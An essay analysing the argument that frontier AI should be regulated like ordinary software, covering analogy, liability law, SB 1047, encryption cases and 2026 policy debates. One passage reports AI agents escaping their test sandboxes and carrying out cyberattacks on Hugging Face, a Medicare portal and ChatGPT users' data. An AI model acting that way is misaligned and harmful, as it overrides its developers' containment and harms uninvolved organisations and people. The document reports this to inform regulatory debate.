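# Comparing Frontier AI with the Software Industry: What It Implies for Regulation and Where It Fails

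## What it means to treat frontier AI as software

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In most countries, a company can sell ordinary software without government permission or a safety review, and some technologists, investors and officials think frontier AI should come to market the same way. Their argument depends on the belief that software has been tolerably safe because careless makers risk losing money and customers, and because makers can usually fix their mistakes.

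### What frontier AI is and who builds it

Researchers often call general-purpose models "foundation models" because a developer trains one model on a broad body of data and then adapts it to many tasks, unlike AI that does one job, such as recommending videos. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal for government oversight, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) reserved the term "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon. They deliberately wrote "could" because nobody can reliably predict which models will turn out to be dangerous, and many of the precautions they propose come before anyone knows. Their definition also excludes narrow models, even harmful ones such as a program that designs toxic molecules, which they thought more targeted rules could cover.

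Legislators need a definition that is easier to measure. California's frontier AI law, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later adjustments (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law uses computing power as a proxy for capability, but the frontier keeps moving. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) objects that a fixed threshold will cover more and more models, eventually including those of small firms that cannot cope with the rules. California's law partly meets this objection by placing its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and by requiring a state department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027. The plain sense of "frontier AI", the most capable models of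 the day, requires neither a threshold nor a judgment about danger.

Few companies build such models because they are so expensive to develop. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Followers can spend much less through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but the stronger model must already exist. The American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compete with Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Some developers release open weights, so anyone can download the model's parameters and run it, and the developer cannot take it back.

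### Trained models and written code

A programmer writing payroll software types instructions to take the gross pay, subtract the tax and print the result. If the payslips are wrong, someone can look for the faulty line and change it.

Developers make an AI model differently from conventional software. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, they start with completely random values that can do nothing useful. Most of these values are weights, the strengths of the connections between small processing units, or "neurons", arranged in layers. During training, the model produces an output for each example, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A language model usually starts by learning to predict the next piece of text. After billions or trillions of examples, this "pre-training" yields a base model with broad knowledge.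 Developers then refine it in "post-training" by training it on selected examples, rewarding outputs that people prefer, and rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

People choose the data, the goal and the tests, and write the training code, but nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that such models "aren't programmed directly by humans" and that their developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

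Researchers disagree about how long that ignorance will last. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability researchers had shifted from the long-term aim of fully understanding models to work that could help safety immediately or within about 18 months. Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that the field had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. If he is right, trained models may become much easier to inspect. But people would still have to find out what a model had learned after training it, whereas a programmer has to decide what a program should do before writing it.

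Ball observes that companies adjust their models' weights almost weekly and that some of these updates resemble bug fixes. But an engineer who wants a model to stop giving bad medical advice has no faulty line of code to correct. She can train the model further or put a filter around it, and then she has to retest it to see whether the behaviour has changed and whether anything else has changed too.

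A frontier AI system also contains plenty of ordinary code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. Such a system is partly written and partly trained, which helps explain why people disagree about whether it is software, with equal confidence on both sides.

### Three claims that people run together

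Taken literally, "AI is software" is a classification that hardly anyone disputes. A model is a very large file of numbers that runs on computers, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls general-purpose AI systems "software programmes" and, in the same chapter, contrasts them with hand-written instructions. Ball also accepts the classification, but he worries that because people can copy software without limit, harmful activity can grow faster than society's defences. He also thinks models are closer in complexity to biological systems than to deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input.

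A different claim is that AI companies resemble software companies. Both sell subscriptions over the internet, change their products often and compete for the same engineers. Because this claim compares industries, the resemblance is a matter of degree, and evidence can count against it. For instance, two students can write a successful phone app in a bedroom but cannot train a frontier model from scratch there.

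The policy conclusion that governments should treat AI as they have treated software does not follow from classifying AI as software or from comparing the two industries. A legislature could agree that AI is software and still require a licence for it, since regulators already review some software in medical devices and aircraft. It could also decide not to license AI because licensing would do more harm than good, even if it denied that AI is software.

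Writers often move from one claim to the next without marking the step. In *AI is just software*, a column about a Chinese open-weight model called Kimi K3, Albergotti (2026) advises readers to replace the word "AI" with "software" in arguments over AI. He writes that large language models are ultimately massive pieces of software, and that innovation in Silicon Valley has often worked best when software is free and open source. He concludes that governments should let the market work and meet the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism by strengthening defences. He may be right about all of this, but the remark about Silicon Valley is a claim about business history, and the advice on bioterrorism needs a reason, beyond AI being software, to think that defences can keep up.

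Labels can influence which policies people favour. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* collected 55 analogies for AI and set out what each emphasises to policymakers. Describing AI as an information technology product suggests business as usual and conventional regulation of that sector, while "black box" draws attention to the loss of human control and understanding. "Frontier" is itself a metaphor that suggests danger, opportunity and thinly policed territory. In a 2011 experiment that the Institute describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order measures more often than people who read about it as a "virus", but the effect was limited, as most people in both groups preferred those measures.

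### Rules before release and liability after harm

To govern AI "as software has been" is to prefer liability after harm to rules before release. A rule before release is a legal duty that applies before any harm occurs, such as a duty to test a product, submit it to an audit or obtain a licence. California's statute contains a mild one, which requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it makes the model available to others. The developer does not need an official's approval. Under liability, a company may release what it likes but has to pay if its product injures someone, and the prospect of paying should make it careful in advance.

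Under negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The standard illustration in British law is *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). A consumer fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, and the House of Lords held that the manufacturer owed reasonable care to a person who had no chance to examine the drink.

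Under strict liability, a firm is liable for the harm it causes however careful it was. In much of the United States, for example, a firm that blasts rock with explosives must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall even if it took every sensible precaution. The neighbour has to prove that the blasting caused the crack, but not that anyone did anything wrong.

An externality is a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, so the price doesn't include it. If criminals take over thousands of cheap, poorly secured internet cameras and use them to knock a hospital's website offline, the hospital bears the loss, while the cameras' owners may notice nothing and the manufacturer has already been paid. Liability can make the manufacturer bear that cost, and a rule can require it to secure the camera before release. Anderljung and colleagues give externalities as their reason for wanting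 guardrails on AI development.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a key debate over whether to regulate AI models or only their uses, and itself favours regulating large developers as companies. People who compare AI with software tend to favour regulating uses. For example, the law punishes someone who commits fraud with a spreadsheet but does not require the spreadsheet to be licensed by a regulator.

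### How ordinary software reaches the market

A company writes a program, tests it for as long as it thinks worthwhile, and sells it. Outside a few sectors, no public authority examines the program beforehand. Software is still subject to the law. Sinofsky (2023) argues in *Software As Part of Everything Is Regulated…As Part of Everything* that software is regulated as part of whatever it is used in, and he objects that separate rules for AI overlook how much regulation already exists. On this view, banking law applies to a bank's software because the software is part of a bank.

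The customer does encounter a different kind of licence, the long agreement shown during installation. The seller's lawyers write it, and an ordinary customer can either accept it or go without the program. Such agreements typically disclaim most promises about quality and cap the damages the customer can recover. After the sale, the company hears about faults from users and security researchers, sometimes only after criminals have found them, and sends out patches to repair the program.

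A buyer who can neither inspect the code nor bargain over the terms has to rely on something else to keep the seller careful. People who defend the arrangement point to four pressures:

- **Liability:** a careless company may have to pay for the harm it causes.
- **Reputation:** customers who hear about a serious failure may stop trusting the company's products.
- **Competition:** a rival can win those customers with something safer or more reliable.
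- **Repair after release:** the company can correct a fault quickly and cheaply once it knows about it, so early mistakes need not do lasting damage.

### How an argument from analogy works

In an argument from analogy, we note that a familiar case, the source, is like a less familiar one, the target, in certain respects, and conclude that the target probably shares some further feature of the source. Here the source is ordinary software, the target is frontier AI, and the further feature is that the public does well enough without rules that apply before release.

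The strength of such an argument depends on whether the similarities are relevant to its conclusion, not on how many there are. Bread and lettuce both come from plants and spoil within days at room temperature, but these similarities don't show that lettuce can be frozen as bread can. Freezing suits bread because ice does little harm to its texture, whereas ice bursts the water-filled cells that make lettuce crisp.

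The philosopher Paul Bartha turns this into two requirements, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the source case, the features that the two cases share must be clearly connected to the feature that the argument carries over to the target. We must also have reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to break it. Courts reason similarly. After the ginger beer case, English judges extended the manufacturer's duty to an engineering firm whose negligent repairs caused a lift to collapse. They refused to apply it when a defective crane injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A crane resembles a lift more than a bottle of ginger beer does, but the duty depended on the victim having had no chance to check for defects.

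Resemblance between AI and software is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the argument. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are similar. So if the four pressures affect an AI developer as they affect a software company, the software argument can hold even though models are trained rather than written line by line. This difference counts against the argument where it weakens one of the pressures, for example by making faults harder to find or repair.

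The software argument also depends on a closer similarity than many other arguments from analogy do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) distinguishes the direct transfer of a policy from looser uses of a comparison, such as widening the range of proposals that people are willing to discuss. The looser uses need only some common ground, whereas transferring a policy requires close similarity. A proposal to treat frontier AI the way software has been treated is a direct transfer, and so is a proposal to treat it the way nuclear power has been treated.

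The software argument could fail in two ways. The four pressures may not have kept software makers as careful as the argument's defenders suppose, in which case there is less success to repeat with frontier AI. Or they may have worked well for software but be too weak for frontier AI, where the harm might exceed what the company could pay for or happen before the company has sold anything.

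## How the comparison is used in arguments about regulation

People who want governments to treat frontier AI as software seldom set out their whole argument. One appeals to the history of the internet, another to product liability, and each leaves the audience to supply the remaining steps. In full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies have not needed permission before releasing general-purpose software.
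2. Liability for harmful use, reputation, competition and later repair have kept the harms of software tolerable.
3. Frontier AI resembles software in the respects that made those pressures work.
4. The law should therefore target harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone.

The first premise is a matter of legal history. The second is a causal claim, and it could be wrong even if software's harms have been tolerable, because most programs may have been unable to do much damage. The third applies software's record to frontier AI.

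The conclusion is also broader than the premises support. Laws that require developers to publish test results or report serious accidents regulate development without requiring permission for it. Much of the disagreement in 2026 was about intermediate rules like these.

"Liability for harmful use" is ambiguous too. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write emails that appear to come from a bank. The phrase could mean that the law punishes only the fraudster, or that it also makes the chatbot's developer pay the victims. In 2024 and 2025, prominent defenders of the comparison wanted the law to pursue people who misuse AI and opposed new liability for developers. By September 2026, a leading opponent of an approval system was arguing that developers' liability made such a system unnecessary.

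### Encryption and code as speech

The first premise has a famous exception. In the early 1990s, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition. This software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Exporting it required a licence, and officials treated posting it on the internet as export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the version that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995.

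Bernstein argued that source code is speech and that the licence was a "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. A district court agreed. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in California upheld the decision by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to convey ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the court ruled. Later that year, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

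The government also tried to influence how companies designed encryption. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while federal agencies kept copies of the keys. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Few customers wanted the chip, and the plan failed. Many technologists concluded that officials understood software poorly and that rules about its design would mostly burden honest people. By 1997 the Clinton administration's policy for online commerce was that the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions.

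Opponents of controls on AI models still cite *Bernstein*, and it could support their conclusion without the second and third premises. If publishing a model is protected speech, a government may be unable to require a licence for it even if the pressures on developers are weak. This argument is strongest for open weights, because a company that sells access to a chatbot or runs AI agents on its own computers isn't publishing the model. But the panel stressed that it was not treating all software as expressive, and its reasoning depended on people reading source code to learn from it, which hardly anyone does with billions of weights.

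The encryption disputes also complicate the claim that software has never needed permission. Much of software's freedom from licensing came from a political and legal fight. Even under the relaxed rules of 2000, companies had to submit many encryption products for a one-time government review before exporting them.

### SB 1047 and the Andreessen Horowitz position

The comparison came up again in 2024 in a dispute over a California bill, SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, test whether a model could cause "critical harm" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules, but developers would not have needed a licence. Late amendments required developers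 to take "reasonable care", the standard used in negligence law.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings, which is close to saying that regulation should depend on how models are used.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, was one of the most forceful opponents of SB 1047. In *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, Brice (2024) reports that Casado called it the worst of the hundreds of AI bills then before American lawmakers because it made developers liable, which he feared would amount to policing software developers. He said such liability was "divergent from 30 to 40 years of policy".

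Casado was describing a break with the past, and such a break can be justified if the new product is more dangerous than the old ones. He allowed for this, saying of developer liability that "maybe it's something worth doing with AI, maybe". He also acknowledged that he was biased as an investor and said he should not be driving the conversation.

Four years before the bill, Casado and his colleague Matt Bornstein argued in *The New Business of AI* (2020) that AI companies differ from software companies. They found that AI companies often kept 50 to 60 percent of their revenue after the direct costs of providing the service, compared with 60 to 80 percent or more for companies selling software by subscription. AI companies spent heavily on computing, and on people to prepare data and handle cases the models got wrong. New customers also kept bringing inputs the developers had not foreseen.

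This doesn't contradict Casado's later position, because the essay was about profits and didn't discuss regulation. It also described the AI companies of 2020, many of which built narrow systems for individual customers. But its point about unusual inputs is relevant to the third premise, because a developer that can't foresee what people will ask of a model will struggle to find the model's faults before release.

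Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, stated its position more fully in January 2025. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues that governments have long regulated technology by how people use it. He writes that Congress helped the internet grow in 1992 without burdening TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data. Similarly, he argues, the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no separate regime for making hammers. He adds that laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade practices already apply to people who use AI, and he wants governments to enforce them better, for instance by giving prosecutors technical training.

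His argument works well for the fraudster with the chatbot, whose crime is the same whatever tool he uses. The hammer is a less helpful example, because a hammer maker can be sued if a defective hammer injures someone. TCP/IP is also an odd match for a frontier model, because it carries data between programs that people have written, whereas a frontier model can write a program and run it.

### Practical reasons for leaving development alone

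Defenders of the comparison also have practical objections to rules on AI development. These objections could be sound even if the four pressures on software makers were weaker than the defenders think.

Nobody has a stable definition of the systems such rules should cover. Thresholds based on computing power go out of date, as Ball objected, and the argument resumed in October 2026 over a draft federal bill. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, said that Anthropic had written the bill. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill set the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California's law. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

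Lawmakers can reduce this problem by updating the threshold or adding a test based on revenue, as California did. Liability also depends on definitions, since a court may have to decide whether a chatbot is a "product" before it can apply product liability. But a court decides this about one system after the harm has occurred, while a legislature has to write its definition for systems that don't exist yet. The objection is therefore stronger against long, detailed statutes than against a short duty that applies to a handful of companies.

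Compliance costs are another worry. Perault writes that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law while startups can't, and that regulating AI models would therefore leave consumers with fewer products. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, reports a harsher charge from Sacks, that Anthropic is pursuing "regulatory capture", by which he means using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet.

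In reply to the objection that regulation favors large companies, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company tries to make proposals that slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. These exemptions answer much of the objection, though a successful startup will eventually outgrow them, and small firms that build on a large developer's model may pay some of that developer's compliance costs through higher prices. Lawsuits are also expensive, and a company with dozens of lawyers has the same advantage in court as it has with a regulator.

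Defenders also doubt that officials know enough to regulate AI well. Sharma (2025), in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, agrees that government lacks the agility and expertise to solve the problem alone and sometimes gives in to industry. She doesn't expect the courts to do better, because people who sue technology companies have had little success. She proposes licensing AI engineers, who would set professional standards and police themselves.

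Her point about the courts weakens the argument that liability is preferable because regulators lack technical knowledge. In a negligence case, a judge or jury has to decide whether a developer tested its model with reasonable care, which also takes technical knowledge. A court does have the advantage of examining something that has already happened, with expert witnesses on both sides.

Officials' lack of knowledge about AI can also be a reason for rules that produce information. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed a plan to require AI companies to submit their technology to outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, as Roll Call's *Senators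 debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. He also wanted developers to preserve the written reasoning that AI agents produce as they work, so that investigators could trace what an agent did and why.

Another objection concerns marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already pose. If anyone can find a dangerous recipe with a search engine, a chatbot that repeats it adds little risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that most research on the misuse of open models had not properly compared them with existing tools. On this view, lawmakers should wait for evidence of added risk before they restrict development.

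Some evidence emerged in 2026, though of a different kind of risk. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes several incidents in which unreleased models escaped the isolated environments where developers test them (sandboxes) and attempted cyberattacks. In one, 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, which provides infrastructure for AI developers. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broken into a nonpublic portal of Australia's Medicare system.

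Studies of marginal risk usually estimate how much a model would help a malicious person. In these incidents, the agents carried out attacks without a malicious customer directing them, so a law aimed at harmful use would have had no customer to punish. It would have to treat the developer as the user, and would then be regulating development. However, the harm reported so far is small compared with that of many ordinary criminal hacks. The incidents show that AI can cause harm in a new way, but not how large such harms could become.

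### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case for expecting familiar pressures to work on AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around the motors, which took decades. If AI spreads the same way, people will have time to notice its faults and correct them.

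Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers often can't make a model safe by changing the model alone, because the harm depends on circumstances the model has no access to. A request for a persuasive email may come from a salesman or a fraudster. An email provider that scans incoming messages for suspicious links is better placed to stop the fraud. They therefore favour resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, over attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations.

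This supports the third premise better than the bare statement that AI is software, because it explains why the old pressures would have time to act. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't agree that the law should leave development alone. They support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also say adoption is slow in fields such as medicine partly because of existing safety regulation, so anyone who uses their essay to oppose regulation is relying partly on the effects of regulation.

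Slow adoption offers less protection against harms that don't depend on widespread adoption. A hospital may take years to introduce an AI system, but a criminal gang can start using one the day it comes out, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not part of any released product. For these harms, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend ordinary security measures, such as monitoring AI systems and giving them only the access they need for a task. It is an open question whether developers will take enough of these measures without a legal duty, or whether the prospect of paying for the damage is enough.

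### The exchange over liability in September 2026

That question became a public argument after the Hugging Face attack. On the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Amodei called for AI development to slow down and asked for an antitrust waiver so that rival companies could coordinate. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and now helps lead the president's council of science advisers, replied that they were free to slow down on their own. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies. He told them to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*.

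The word "supersedes" points to a real danger. Under American law, federal approval of certain high-risk medical devices blocks many lawsuits over their design, so a company with approval can be less exposed to lawsuits than one without it. But this is because of how Congress wrote the statute, and a law on AI could state that approval is no defence.

Sacks told CBS News that the fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), but he was open to some rules for developers. He told Bloomberg that transparency and auditing standards would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to a Chinese-language account of the interview by 凤凰网, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026).

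He also said in that interview that he agreed with Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, under President Biden. Wright (2026) reports in *A Reminder From Lina Khan* that Khan had written that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". They agreed that existing law applies to AI companies, but Khan's version is considerably tougher. She said that the authorities can charge companies and their chief executives for "creating and releasing dangerous, unvetted, or defective products", which would imply that developers have a duty to vet their products before release.

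Khan was also less trusting of competition, which the second premise treats as a safeguard. She cited a 1934 Supreme Court decision about a company that sold children sweets with an element of gambling. The court held that a company competes unfairly when its conduct forces more scrupulous rivals to choose between copying it and losing business. Khan suggested that the same law could apply to an AI developer that behaves dangerously, knowing that its rivals may feel compelled by competition to do the same.

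In his Talking Points Memo article, Josh Marshall attacked the second premise more directly. He agreed with Sacks that liability is a key issue but described the last quarter century of Big Tech as a story of "improperly accounted for externalities". If he is right, software's harms may look tolerable partly because the companies responsible didn't have to pay for them.

At the hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product," and added that people who make a product recklessly should answer for the damage. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under both civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call reports that the bill would cover reckless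 design by developers and reckless deployment by users.

Recklessness is generally harder to prove than negligence because the victim has to show that the defendant disregarded a serious risk, not just that it was careless. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same hearing that existing liability law is flexible enough to apply to AI, but he encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. He also warned that criminal hacking laws may require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

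Hawley supports testing as well as liability. Another of his bills, co-sponsored by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to test advanced AI. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) describes a Senate hearing in May 2023 at which Hawley had sounded more sceptical of regulators. He said that agencies usually "get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry who was there as a witness, answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself. He had a point, because a company may take precautions even if no case goes to trial, but only if it expects that victims could win.

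Marcus returned to the subject on 17 September 2026, after Sacks shared an interview in which the investor Joe Lonsdale called for liability and attacked regulation. Marcus agreed about liability but called the choice between the two a false dichotomy, because commercial aviation has both. Karen Kornbluh, a former director of the National AI Office, added that the car, drug and financial services industries have government standards, verification, incident reporting and investigation as well as liability.

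Marcus and Kornbluh's examples show that a country can have both liability and regulation. The European Union will soon provide an example closer to AI. From 9 December 2026 it will apply strict liability to standalone software, as Constantin notes, and its AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. But it doesn't follow that AI needs both. Payroll software works well enough without an approval system, and Sacks could say that AI is more like payroll software than an airliner. Marcus and Kornbluh need a reason to reject the third premise, such as the scale of the possible harm or the difficulty of repairing it.

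None of these people addressed the premises by number, but their statements imply roughly the following positions:

| Speaker | Software's record (premises 1 and 2) | Likeness of AI to software (premise 3) | Leave development alone (conclusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casado | Accepts, and opposes liability for developers | Leaves some room for doubt | Largely accepts |
| Perault | Accepts, with liability falling on the wrongdoer | Accepts | Accepts |
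| Sacks | Accepts, and relies on developers' liability | Accepts | Accepts in part: no approval system, but independent audits |
| Khan | Doubts that competition is a safeguard | Holds that the same laws apply to AI | Rejects: companies must not release unvetted products |
| Hawley | Values lawsuits but wants new law to support them | Treats AI agents as products | Rejects: wants government testing |
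| Marcus and Kornbluh | Consider liability necessary but insufficient | Prefer comparisons with aviation and drugs | Reject |

For now, the White House prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 it announced that AI executives had signed a commitment to safety values, including "layers of controls and audits". President Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Venture capitalists and AI founders in San Francisco welcomed the administration's hands-off approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*. At the Senate hearing the next day, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that such commitments could be "empty declarations". But they may have some legal force. Ohm pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices, and a company that publicly promises to test its models and then doesn't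 may be deceiving its customers.

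## What software makers have been liable for, and what AI developers face

American software companies have largely escaped product liability, though David Sacks told AI companies in September 2026 that it already disciplines them. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that software has long had an "implicit liability wall". This protection comes from several separate rules about contracts, financial losses and publishing, not from an exemption passed by Congress, and each rule leaves some victims able to sue. AI developers start with the same protection, but the lawsuits against them so far have tested it where it is weakest.

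### Licences that cap the damages

A customer who wants compensation for faulty software first has to show that the licence doesn't rule it out. The leading American case on such licences concerned a telephone directory that ProCD sold on CD-ROM, for about $150 to the public and more to businesses. A licence inside the box restricted the cheaper version to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought that version in a shop and resold the listings online. He argued that he couldn't have agreed to terms he hadn't seen when he paid.

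In *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Zeidenberg had accepted the licence terms by using the software after he had a chance to read them and return it for a refund. Such a licence binds the buyer unless it breaks a general rule of contract law, for instance by being "unconscionable", meaning so unfair that a court will not enforce it.

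Unlike Zeidenberg, the construction company M.A. Mortenson was complaining about a fault in the software. In December 1993 it used a program made by Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. The program displayed the same error message 19 times on the day Mortenson prepared the bid. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the job and then found that its price was about $1.95 million too low. In an internal memo written before Mortenson ordered the software, Timberline had recorded a bug and concluded that it did not appear to be a major problem. Other customers had had the same problem, and some had received a newer version.

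Timberline's licence limited its liability to the fee Mortenson had paid. Writing for Washington State's highest court, Johnson (2000) upheld the limit in *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation*, although Mortenson said its staff had never seen the licence. A dissent in *MA Mortenson Co v. Timberline Software Corp* would have treated the licence as a proposal, which Mortenson was free to refuse, to change a contract the two companies had already made.

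Mortenson was partly at fault because it ignored 19 warnings, but the cap would have applied even if the program had given none. Timberline owed no more than the licence fee whether the bid was wrong by $2,000 or $2 million, so its legal risk did not grow with the harm its software could do.

The judges in *ProCD* had an economic reason for enforcing licences. They thought prices would go "through the ceiling" if sellers had to pay for every loss that followed from a shortfall in their software, and they expected competition to protect buyers, because a rival could offer better terms. Two of the four pressures on software makers, liability and competition, are therefore less independent than they look, because the court let companies contract out of liability on the expectation that competition would protect buyers. Where buyers don't compare liability clauses, or every seller uses the same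 one, liability and competition may both do little to protect them.

But a licence binds only its parties, as the Seventh Circuit observed, so it can't stop a bystander from suing. And under the commercial code that nearly every American state has adopted, courts presume that a clause limiting damages for bodily injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, though they don't presume this when the clause limits damages for commercial losses.

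### Financial losses, products and publishers

A bystander has no contract to sue on, so she has to sue in tort, the part of the law that covers wrongs such as negligence. But under the economic loss rule, purely financial losses usually can't be recovered in tort. Suppose a faulty program controls the lift in an office building. A visitor who breaks his leg when the lift falls can sue the program's maker for negligence, but a top-floor café that loses customers because the lift stops for a week probably can't.

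Courts have two main reasons for the rule. Businesses that deal with each other can divide financial risks by contract, and a court shouldn't rewrite their bargain. Financial losses can also spread almost without limit, from the café to its baker and from the baker to the flour mill. The rule applies to every industry, but it protects software makers especially well because people usually lose money, time or data when software fails and are seldom injured.

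Product liability offers an injured person an easier route than negligence, but only if a "product" caused the injury. The law developed around tangible objects. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court in California held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass, and suggested that software might also count as a product.

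A chatbot can resemble the encyclopedia when someone asks it whether a mushroom is safe to eat, or the chart when it steers a drone. Calling AI "software" doesn't settle which comparison applies, because judges have not classified software consistently. In the Mortenson case, for example, the court accepted that software is a "good" under the law of sales, but that does not determine whether it is a product in tort.

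A negligence claim does not require the software to be a product, but according to Hyperdimensional, lawyers have struggled to define the standard of care for software developers. All large programs have bugs, so finding one after an accident doesn't prove that the developer was careless.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also protects internet companies by preventing courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provides. If a Facebook user posts a lie about her neighbour, the neighbour can sue her but not Facebook. Because the section covers only other people's content, it doesn't protect software makers in general, and it may not protect the developer of a chatbot that composes its own answers. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text could fall outside it.

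Physical injury has always been the main exception to software makers' protection from liability. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over the crash of a Toyota Camry that had accelerated out of control, after experts testified about flaws in its throttle software. Because a car is plainly a product, the court did not have to decide whether code is one too.

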